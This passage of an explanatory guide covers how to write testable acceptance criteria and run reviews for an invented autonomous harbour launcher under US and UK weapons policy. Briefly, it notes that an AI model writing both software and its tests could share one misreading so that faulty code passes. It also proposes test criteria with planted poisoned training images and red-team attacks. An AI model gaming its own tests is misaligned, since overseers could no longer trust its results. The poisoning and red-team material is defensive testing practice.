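It also handles a jammed link and an overworked operator the same way, because the launcher responds to a missing answer whatever the cause. An enemy who wants to use the harbour's launcher to sink a ferry now has to keep the operator from answering for more than a minute, get the ferry into a closed channel and fool two different sensors.

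The rule still lets some attack boats through. About 2 in 100 will fail one of the checks by chance, and an enemy who learns to hide from either sensor will get more through whenever the operator can't answer. For boats that nobody has confirmed, the rule also departs from the 2021 guide's advice on lost links, so the owners would have to document the exception. That exception would probably also need senior review, because the operator can't supervise while out of contact.

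If the owners decide that no machine should fire at a boat that nobody has confirmed, they can delete the second paragraph to make the specification consistent. They would also have to reword the duty to defend the harbour when communications fail, because a working jammer would then defeat the launcher every time. The money for a second sensor would be better spent on the buried cable and a floating barrier across the channel.

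## Write acceptance criteria that a test can fail

Under the harbour's new default, the launcher may fire at a boat nobody has confirmed if two independent checks classify it as hostile. No test could show that this rule is wrong, because if both checks mistake a ferry for an attack boat and the launcher sinks it, the system has done what the rule allows. Before they accept the system, the owners also need to state how often the combined classification may be wrong, and under what conditions.

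The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often inconsistent, subjective or untestable. In one example, a robot arm must grasp a tool but also touch no objects. The guidebook describes two common mistakes. Some engineers specify so much detail that the designer has nothing left to decide. Others delete everything about autonomy as untestable, leaving one broad sentence that gives the designer almost no guidance.

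### A template with seven entries

The two columns below state what the harbour's launcher must achieve when nobody can reach it. The figures are invented, like the harbour.

| Entry | Duty to act | Duty to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | One attack boat in the closed channel, at up to 50 m/s, with the link jammed and the standing permission in force | Any other boat in the closed channel, with the same link, permission and software |
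| Required behaviour | Stop the boat before the 1 km line | Do not launch at it |
| Threshold | At least 90% of attacks | At most 1 boat in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Test method | Live runs against remote-controlled boats | Recorded radar and camera data, played through the real software |
| Adversary assumed | Has a jammer and knows how long the permission lasts | Can disguise a civilian boat but can't alter the software |
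| Consequence of failing the test | No standing permission until the supplier repairs the system and repeats both tests | The same |

The last row matters because without it a failed test can turn into a negotiation over whether the result was really so bad.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 follows from the owners' judgement that a wrong engagement is 50 times as bad as a missed one, which requires about 98% confidence in each target. In their example of 2,000 radar tracks, the two checks together recognised 98 of the 100 attack boats. To meet the 98% requirement, the launcher can fire wrongly at no more than about two of the other 1,900 boats, or roughly 1 in 950. The commander who signs for the limit should also see that it allows the launcher to fire at about two civilian boats for every 98 attack boats.

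### One accuracy score can hide a bad trade

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines three common measures. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of boats flagged as hostile that really are hostile. Recall is the share of hostile boats that the software flags.

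Suppose the supplier offers three versions of the software, and the launcher fires at every boat the software flags. The owners test each version on the same 2,000 tracks. In the last column, M is the loss from missing one attack boat.

| Version | Attack boats missed | Civilian boats flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 99.0% | 80% | 100% | 20M |
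| B | 1 | 19 | 99.0% | 99% | 84% | 951M |
| C | 2 | 14 | 99.2% | 98% | 88% | 702M |

A supplier who replaced version A with version C could truthfully report better accuracy. Version C would stop 18 more attack boats but also fire at 14 civilian ones, and by the owners' valuation the loss would be 35 times as large. Software that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate on these tracks. None of the three versions is acceptable, because A misses too many attack boats and the other two fire at too many civilians.

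Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of attack and civilian boats, as the classifier's false alarms did earlier. The harbour's limits don't have this problem because they are error rates per attack boat and per civilian boat.

The supplier also has to meet both limits with the same version and settings. Making the classifier more likely to call a boat hostile improves one result and worsens the other, so a supplier who could change that setting between tests might pass both with a system that can't meet both limits at any single setting.

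### How many trials are enough

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, testers run enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all.

For small failure rates, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million. The harbour gets 10,000 civilian boats a year, so its owners could record 3,000 in under four months, but recording three million would take 300 years.

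The duty to act has a looser limit. A launcher that stopped only 90% of attack boats would have a 4.7% chance of stopping 29 in a row, so 29 successes in 29 runs would be enough. But that is a harsh test for a good system. The next table shows what happens if the owners allow a few failures but require more runs.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a launcher with a true success rate of 97% passes |
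|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 41% |
| 1 | 46 | 60% |
| 2 | 61 | 72% |

In every row, a launcher with a true success rate of 90% or less has at most a 5% chance of passing. The extra runs protect the supplier of a good system, which would otherwise fail more often than not.

The owners have to choose a row before testing starts. If they let a supplier repeat the 29-run test until it passed, a launcher that stops only 90% of boats would have a 38% chance of passing within ten attempts. A supplier may still repair a real fault and start again, but the report should list every attempt.

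The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine runs on one calm afternoon provide very little evidence of how the system performs in fog. Simulation allows millions of trials, but they measure the failure rate in the simulated harbour, where the waves may differ from real ones. The owners can at least use the simulator to predict the result of each live run and check how often it is right.

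### The 1993 arguments about very low failure rates

Two 1993 papers made the classic case that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and nobody could run enough tests to show that they do.

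Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London concluded that an assessor who began with no strong opinion, and then watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. They argued that other evidence, such as a careful development process, was too weak to supply the missing confidence.

Later work has found ways to get more out of a modest amount of testing. In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby analysed a complex system with a backup so simple that it might contain no faults at all. The chance that both fail together is at most the chance that the complex system fails multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. In the harbour, the backup is the monitor that blocks launches outside the closed channel. If testing shows that the firing software orders such a launch at most once in 1,000 times,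 and the engineers are 99% sure that the monitor has no faults, the combined figure is

0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

But the 99% is a judgement. A mathematical proof of the monitor's code could support it, while a few thousand trials could not. The argument also covers only the launches that the monitor can block.

The 1993 arguments matter much more for a launch that no person or system ordered than for the harbour's targeting errors. Testing can check a limit of 1 in 1,000 for targeting errors, but the owners may want a limit nearer to one in a million for such a launch. Evidence for that lower limit will have to come mostly from the design of the firing circuit and from tests of its separate parts.

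### An enemy who picks the worst conditions

Random trials measure average performance, but an enemy can choose when and how to attack. Suppose the camera can't recognise an attack boat with the low sun directly behind it, and this happens in one run in 100. A series of 29 random runs has a 75% chance of missing this condition. A series of 3,000 would include it about 30 times, but the launcher could fail in all of those runs and still pass easily by stopping 99% of the boats overall, even though an enemy who attacked only with the sun in that position would get through every time.

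The owners should therefore apply the 90% limit separately to each condition an enemy could choose, such as low sun, fog or heavy swell. They can't test every combination. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook estimates that a system could easily face billions or trillions of them. Even ten conditions with four settings each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million.

Combinatorial testing, which the 2024 manual recommends, reduces the number of runs needed. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings for those ten conditions. They would include low sun together with an approach from the east, but could miss a failure that also needed a heavy swell.

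Other methods search for problems directly. Boundary-search software runs a simulation many times to find where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour, and testers then try those conditions on the water. The guidebook also describes a team that applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after the aircraft had been through its mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

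The owners can also hire a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Its criterion needs a budget instead of a failure rate:

> Six people, given the full design documents, two spare launchers and eight weeks, shall find no repeatable way to make the system fire at a civilian boat or let an attack boat through.

The system fails this criterion if the red team finds even one repeatable attack, because a real enemy could use it every time. Passing shows only that these six people found no such attack in eight weeks. The guidebook warns that assumptions about how an adversary behaves may not match real threats, and a better-funded enemy could spend years on the problem. Using the 3/n rule to convert the red team's failed attempts into a probability would be misleading, since the enemy will not pick its methods at random from the red team's list.

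### Measuring human judgement

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Before a weapon enters service, top officials must verify that its displays, doctrine and training allow those levels. The directive's glossary defines "fielding" and "target selection", but not this phrase. British policy has relied on a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", since 2022.

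Such phrases are necessarily loose because they have to cover everything from a ship's gun to a slow drone. The owners of one weapon in one harbour can be more exact.

| What to measure | Criterion while the link works |
|---|---|
| Time to decide | When three boats arrive together, the operator has at least 20 seconds to examine each before the default applies |
| Information shown | The screen shows the camera picture, the channel boundary, the time left and what the launcher will do if nobody answers. When testers blank the screen without warning, operators can state the last two in 90% of trials |
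| Planted errors caught | Operators reject at least 90% of the civilian boats that testers have made the software label hostile, and confirm at least 95% of the attack boats |
| Time to halt | When a ferry enters the line of flight, the operator presses "cancel" within 5 seconds in 90% of trials, and the interceptor aborts within 1 second |

The 90% figure for planted errors comes from the earlier calculation of how good an operator must be for a confirmation to justify firing. The second figure is also necessary, because an operator who rejected every boat would catch every planted error. The standard may be hard to meet, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment did poorly when the suggestion was wrong.

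Catching 29 planted errors out of 29 would demonstrate the 90%. The errors should be about as common as in service, because operators who expect frequent errors will look harder than usual. In the harbour's calculation, about one flagged boat in six was a false alarm, so a test with 29 errors would need around 180 alerts. Testers should also spread the errors across different operators and shifts, because a perfect score from the best operator at noon does not show how a tired one performs at four in the morning. The Department of Defense's guidebook likewise calls for measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue.

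Testers can also use planted errors to check for what the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies.

None of this works when the link is down. The human judgement is then the one the commander made when she granted the standing permission. Testers could give her a traffic forecast that mentions a sailing regatta and see whether she refuses or shortens the permission.

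Turning the phrase into numbers loses much of its meaning. Testers can plant only the mistakes they think of, and they may not think of a ceasefire that began an hour ago or a crew waving a white shirt. Noticing such things is much of the reason for having a person there. An operator who confidently rejects a boat in an exercise may hesitate to do so in a war, with a superior officer watching. The four measures also do not show whether anyone accepts responsibility for the decision. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical measures of AI systems in general may not match their performance in operations. It recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the measures together.

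The numbers are still useful, because without them almost any screen with a button could count as appropriate human judgement. The owners should treat them as minimums, so a system that fails any of the four should not pass. Even if a system meets them all, reviewers still need to ask whether the operator is really deciding anything.

### Security requirements have to be in the contract

A supplier is obliged to deliver only what the contract specifies. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined five weapons programmes. Three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them, although the Pentagon's own guidance had already warned, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." The report also found contracts with no criteria for accepting or rejecting the work, or no way to verify it.

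Contractors told the auditors that requests for proposals often contained general phrases such as "be cyber resilient", according to HSToday. The contractors said they couldn't tell from such phrases what the government wanted or how to design for it.

GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps write guidance on putting security requirements, acceptance criteria and verification into contracts. The Air Force already had some guidance. The Army published its guidance in March 2022, and GAO has closed that recommendation. The recommendations to the Navy and the Marine Corps are still open. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish the new instruction by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the report.

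The Pentagon has issued a manual for testing the security of all its systems during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Better testing will find more weaknesses, but a customer whose contract has no security criteria may have to pay extra to have the weaknesses fixed.

Safety work has the same problem. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) warns that a programme will probably miss its safety requirements if the contract's statement of work doesn't list the safety tasks. The guide also recommends that engineers define how they will verify each safety requirement.

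For the harbour, "be cyber resilient" could become three criteria:

- The launcher rejects every forged, altered, expired or repeated message in a set of 10,000, and accepts every genuine one within half a second.
- The red team finds no way to cause or block a launch through the network, the maintenance laptop or a software update.
- An outside laboratory secretly adds poisoned images to a copy of the training data, and the supplier's screening finds them before training begins.

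The first criterion again pairs two duties, because a launcher could resist every forgery by rejecting everything. The third uses a planted error for the supplier to test the screening directly.

The tests need checking too. Under Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as code that people wrote. The rules also cover automated tests, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical for safety or security. If one model wrote both the launcher's software and its tests, the same misreading of the specification could appear in both, and the launcher would pass.

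### What US and UK test guidance covers

The most useful rule in the US manual for operational tests is that testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and wrong inputs, and it should grow over time. For the harbour's classifier, this would stop the supplier from tuning the software to the test. The owners should also limit how often the supplier can retest on the same images, since each score reveals a little about them.

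The manual requires tests against data poisoning, evasion and other attacks on AI. But it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. So it would cover the harbour's image classifier but not the agent that reads shipping notices, even though the agent's behaviour is harder to predict.

Officials reviewing a weapon before it enters service must also see proof that its makers can reprogram it with "sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. The harbour's owners could set a limit of 72 hours, including rerunning the test on the 3,000 recorded boats. The live runs would probably take longer, so the standing permission should stay off until the live runs are complete.

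The 2025 guidebook recommends some practices that are less strict than the template, including task-based certification, which moves away from passing or failing individual requirements and towards judging whether the system can perform a whole task. The owners could approve the harbour's system first to track boats, then to launch at confirmed boats, and later to launch at unconfirmed ones. That order makes sense because each stage provides evidence before the next adds danger. But the guidebook acknowledges that judging a whole task can be subjective, so each stage still needs limits that the system could fail to meet.

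The guidebook also calls for testing to continue after a weapon enters service, partly because the worst failures may be too rare to appear beforehand. This is a reasonable addition to earlier testing, but it would be a poor reason to field the harbour's last stage early, since the people in the channel would then be part of the trial.

The British Ministry of Defence's main rules for military AI are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, November 2024). They cover a system's whole life, including testing, and require defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Like the US documents, they leave the numerical limits for a particular weapon to the people in charge of it.

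### Assurance cases

By this stage, the harbour's owners have results from live runs, recordings, red teams and circuit analysis, and somebody has to explain how they fit together. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. British military projects have long had to produce one for safety, called a safety case. The US guidebook now recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

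The argument starts with a claim, such as "the launcher will rarely fire at a civilian boat while the link is jammed". The writers break this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test:

- The two checks rarely make the same mistake.
- The monitor blocks every launch outside the channel.
- The standing permission always expires on time.

The writers attach evidence to each claim and explain why it is sufficient. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false. One defeater for the first claim is that the enemy could tow a reflector and a painted screen behind a ferry, and the writers would have to answer it with trials of that disguise.

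Writing the argument down can expose a gap that would be hard to see in the test reports alone. If no test covered both sensors together, the first claim would have no evidence to support it. The written argument also shows how doubt accumulates. If the argument needs five claims and the owners are 95% sure of each, they may be only about 75% sure that all five are true.

The main criticism, made by Leveson and shared by the Nimrod report, is that the writers look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away evidence that it is not. Listing defeaters helps only if the writers try hard to find them, and a supplier waiting for payment has little reason to. The owners could pay a second team with access to the same evidence to argue that the launcher is unsafe. They should also require the case to include every failed run and every successful red-team attack, even from earlier versions,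 and to explain why each could not happen again.

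## Run the review and record the decision

The harbour's assurance case is useful only if its reviewers have time to find its weak points and the power to stop the project. If they get the documents the night before and they all want the launcher in service by spring, the review will probably change nothing.

### Before and during the meeting

The chair should have these documents two weeks before the review that could switch on the standing permission: the authority table, the threat model, the log of known conflicts, all test results, including failures, the assurance case, and the second team's argument that the launcher is unsafe. If any of them is missing, the chair postpones the meeting.

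The Pentagon's September 2026 rules on AI-assisted programming require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. MeriTalk reports that this record goes into the software's evidence package. The harbour's reviewers could use it to check whether one model wrote both the launcher's code and its tests.

An operator from the night shift should attend, because the specification assumes the operator can judge a boat in 20 seconds. The harbour master should also attend and can speak for the ferries and fishing boats. The supplier answers questions and leaves before the decision. The project manager stays for the decision but has no vote on safety findings.

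An independent reviewer is someone whose pay, promotion and next contract don't depend on the delivery date. At least the chair and the safety engineer should be independent. The harbour commander can't be, because she needs the launcher, but she has to attend the review because she grants the standing permission.

Anyone present can log a conflict, but only the chair can close it. Closing it requires either a changed requirement and a test result, or a named official's signature accepting the risk. The chair shouldn't allow "noted" as an outcome, because it lets a project carry an unresolved conflict through every later review marked as handled.

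### A completed finding

This is how the harbour's central conflict might look in the log. The details are invented, as before.

| Entry | Finding 7 |
|---|---|
| Requirements | "The system shall defend the harbour when communications fail." "An operator shall confirm every target." |
| When they conflict | Four boats arrive together, or one boat arrives and the link stays down for more than 55 seconds |
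| Evidence | Timing calculation: the interceptor hits the fourth boat at 105 seconds, 250 m inside the line |
| Decision | Lay a buried cable to the operator. Replace both requirements with the 80-second default. Keep the standing permission off until the tests below succeed |
| Rejected | A second operator alone, who could not help if the link were dead |
| Dissent | The harbour master would forbid any launch at an unconfirmed boat and spend the money on a floating barrier |
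| Tests that close it | With the link jammed, 29 interceptions in 29 runs and no launch at 3,000 recorded civilian boats. With the link working, four boats and one operator |
| Remaining risk | When nobody answers, the launcher may fire at up to 1 in 1,000 civilian boats in the closed channel |
| Accepted by | A named official, for 12 months |
| Reopen if | Anyone reports a boat faster than 50 m/s, the supplier retrains the classifier, or a ferry route changes |

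The dissent should stay in the record after the decision. If the launcher later sinks a ferry, investigators will want to know whether anybody predicted it, and the next review board will want to know why the others disagreed.

The official who accepts the risk must be senior enough, and how engineers express the risk can change which official that is. In US practice, an armed service's top acquisition official accepts the most serious risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts the next level, and the programme manager accepts the rest. In the example bands of MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard, a deadly hazard with a probability just under 1 in 1,000 falls into the second level.

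Those bands refer to the life of the equipment, though, and the harbour's limit is per boat. Suppose 20 civilian boats a year stray into the closed channel while nobody can answer the launcher, and the launcher serves for 20 years. If it only just meets its limit, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 0.33.

A one-in-three chance belongs in the highest level, so an engineer who copied "1 in 1,000" into the form would send it to the wrong reviewer.

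### What the US senior review checks

For some autonomous weapons, the Pentagon requires an additional review by three of its most senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The Department of Defense directive lists seven things for them to verify each time.

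| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The system stays within the intended limits, or stops or asks | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for this | No separate check |
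| Safety and security | The design minimises failures | The safeguards are in place, and somebody watches for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the system in realistic conditions, and its makers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training | No separate check | Training and doctrine are adequate, and the users review them periodically |
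| Displays and controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand them and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The second review no longer separately checks the limits on time and area or the risk to the harbour's ferries. The directive's general rules still call for tests of those limits, but the owners should present results on both subjects to the officials deciding whether to field the launcher.

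The fourteen checks include no numbers and don't cover contradictions between requirements, so the harbour's original specification might well pass the first review. A launcher that always waits for the operator satisfies the checks on human judgement and on stopping or asking. Reviewers probably wouldn't discover that it can't defend the harbour unless someone insisted on realistic tests against an enemy with a jammer.

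Experts differ widely in how demanding they say this review is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, calls the process "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a simple checklist of requirements any weapon should already meet. His office rewrote the directive, so he has reason to make the review sound easy. The list supports his description, but how hard it is to pass depends on how much evidence the three officials demand for each item, and their reviews aren't public.

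### Exemptions, exclusions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles, aircraft or bases against equipment, when an attack is too fast or too large for ordinary control
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
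- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

The harbour case nearly meets the second exemption. People work in the port, the attack boats are equipment with nobody aboard, and 100 seconds is time-critical, but the operator can't supervise over a dead link. The designers wrote the 80-second default for the case in which no operator can intervene, so the supplier would have a weak argument if it replied that the directive only requires a system to be "designed" to let operators intervene and that the enemy caused the jamming. The default should go to senior review. A programme unsure of its position can ask the directive's working group, which includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists. A programme that claims an exemption should document it before development and again before fielding.

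Commanders also need specific approval to modify a system, or use it, in a way that falls outside the exemptions. If the harbour's launcher entered service as a system that requires confirmation of every target, the commander could not later switch on the default and treat it as a routine change of settings.

The directive doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so the AI agent that can disconnect a power grid isn't subject to this review. In the harbour, the owners could similarly argue that the agent that reads shipping notices isn't part of a weapon if they bought it as a separate office tool. Reviewers should include everything that can influence whom the launcher fires at.

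In cases of "urgent military need", any official involved in the senior review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the testing and legal review requirements still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver can last or require the senior review to take place later.

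Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. They note that the Pentagon need not tell the committees if a waiver runs longer than expected, and suggest that Congress require this too. A harbour system fielded under a waiver should have a date on which its standing permission turns off automatically unless the review has taken place.

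### When a changed weapon needs another review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the approval's scope. The directive does not define "substantially". Suppose something changes after the harbour's launcher has passed the review.

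| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| The supplier enlarges the text on the operator's screen | No |
| The supplier retrains the classifier on images taken in fog | Unclear, because the algorithm has changed but its job has not |
| The navy moves the launcher to a port with a busy ferry terminal | Probably |
| The owners allow it to engage low-flying drones | Yes, because the targets are new |
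| The enemy starts disguising attack boats as ferries | Yes, unless the approval anticipated disguises |

The last change happens without anyone touching the launcher, so a project that reviews changes only when an engineer submits a modification form will miss it. The retrained classifier is the hardest case because small changes in training can alter which boats the software misidentifies. The owners can avoid most of the argument by writing the scope into the original approval: boats travelling at up to 50 metres a second, this channel, the tested range of visibility and one named version of the classifier. A retrained version would then at least have to repeat the acceptance tests, and the owners could reasonably keep the old approval if the results stayed within the approved limits.

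### How often the review has been used

Nobody outside the government seems to know whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it for those that did. Horowitz also reports that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. If so, some of them may never have proposed one.

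After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process with DefenseScoop (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. This is a little odd because the primer uses the directive's definition, which the Phalanx gun has met for decades.

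Congress should learn more from an annual report, first due at the end of 2025, that must list approved lethal autonomous weapons, waivers and systems under review (DefenseScoop, 2024). The law sends the report to the defence committees, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to see what a successful application looks like.

### Where the directive stands

The White House memorandum's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, but in early December the January 2023 edition was still the latest published text. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, even if the revision is not published. A project team should check the Pentagon's directives website before each review instead of relying on a saved copy.

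Under the memorandum, the revised text must be consistent with a policy that military AI be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, the harbour's default fails this during an outage, because nobody can monitor or correct the launcher. A looser reading would accept the commander's time limit and the guard's key as the means of correction. The owners would be wise to record which reading they relied on.

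Congress may write its own rules for autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft of the 2027 defence bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force. The Senate draft sets more detailed minimum standards but does not address waivers. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill. A separate Senate bill introduced in June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

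### The counter-drone memo makes delay a risk

In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how officials approve defences against drones. The memo covers aircraft, not the harbour's boats, but it addresses the same trade-off. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat delay itself as an operational risk. The counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for the services to use.

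The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* lists the main terms:

- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.
- Officials should use interim or conditional approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
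- Anyone who denies a request must write down why and send the reasons to the task force.
- If nobody decides within 30 days, the requester notifies the Defense Secretary's office.

The memo does not change the rules on when forces may use these defences, and it does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Under it, officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction also removed a line assigning a particular deputy general counsel to help coordinate a fielding review. The footnote describes this change as removing references to that post, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why it was made.

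The limit on repeat reviews makes sense when one base has already tested the same equipment for the same job. But people often need a review to find out whether a change "creates a new risk". For example, moving a net-firing interceptor from a desert base to one beside a motorway could create a new risk even though the equipment is the same. Somebody independent of the requester could spend a day on a short list of questions about surroundings, software, targets and bystanders, and order a full review if any answer had changed.

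### The case for speed and the case against

A base with no defence is also dangerous. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general issued an advisory titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). A year-long review leaves people exposed while it runs, and the official who ordered it rarely has to answer for what happens in that time. Requiring that official to record the harm that waiting could cause is an improvement.

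The harbour's figures show how much the case for speed depends on the threat. Let M again be the loss from missing one attack boat, and suppose one comes each year. A launcher that stops 90% of them prevents a loss of 0.9M a year, so each month of delay costs

0.9M ÷ 12 = 0.075M.

The owners think a wrongful engagement is 50 times as bad as a missed boat. A month of review is therefore worth its cost if it has at least a

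0.075 ÷ 50 = 0.0015

chance, or about 1 in 670, of preventing one wrongful engagement during the launcher's life. A competent reviewer could surely do better than that. But if a boat comes every week, a month's delay costs 3.9M, and the review needs about a 1 in 13 chance of finding such a fault. For a harbour under weekly attack, it would be reasonable to stop reviewing sooner.

The team mentioned earlier found 50 more safety-critical issues in an uncrewed aircraft after its mandatory reviews, which is evidence that an additional review can be very useful. But this was one aircraft with unusual software, and a repeat review by people using the same checklist might find very little.

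The strongest objection to the memo is that it makes approving a request less work than refusing one, which gives an overworked official a reason to approve. An official who refuses has to write reasons and send them to a task force whose job is to remove barriers. The published terms require no similar record of the danger created by an approval. The harbour's log could correct this by requiring every approval or refusal to include one line on the risk of acting and one on the risk of waiting.

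Senior officials push the same way. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January strategy memo, in which he asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That can't serve as a general rule, because for the harbour it is true at some attack rates and false at others, though it may be true of software that sorts supply orders. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine is more cautious. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

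The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses autonomous systems. It plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

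Exercises are a good source of evidence and can expose faults that no document would. But if a weapon needs senior review, it must pass that review or receive a waiver before anyone can collect data on its performance in combat. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not restrict research, prototyping or experiments, but the directive counts any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding.

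Interim approval is probably the best compromise for the harbour. The owners can put the confirmed launches into service at once and keep the standing permission off while the review continues. If the enemy has no jammer, this provides most of the protection while an operator still checks each boat. A jammer would leave very little of that protection until the buried cable is in place, so the owners should lay the cable first.

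### Safety boards, lawyers and other governments

The senior review comes on top of more routine checks that apply to many more weapons. US armed services have boards of specialists who examine weapon safety, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. Their members know fuzes, explosives and firing circuits far better than an under secretary does, so they are the right people to ask whether the harbour's launcher could fire in a lightning storm. They may be less able to help determine whether the classifier can tell a ferry from an attack boat.

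Lawyers ask whether the weapon can be used lawfully. The directive requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges many other countries, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

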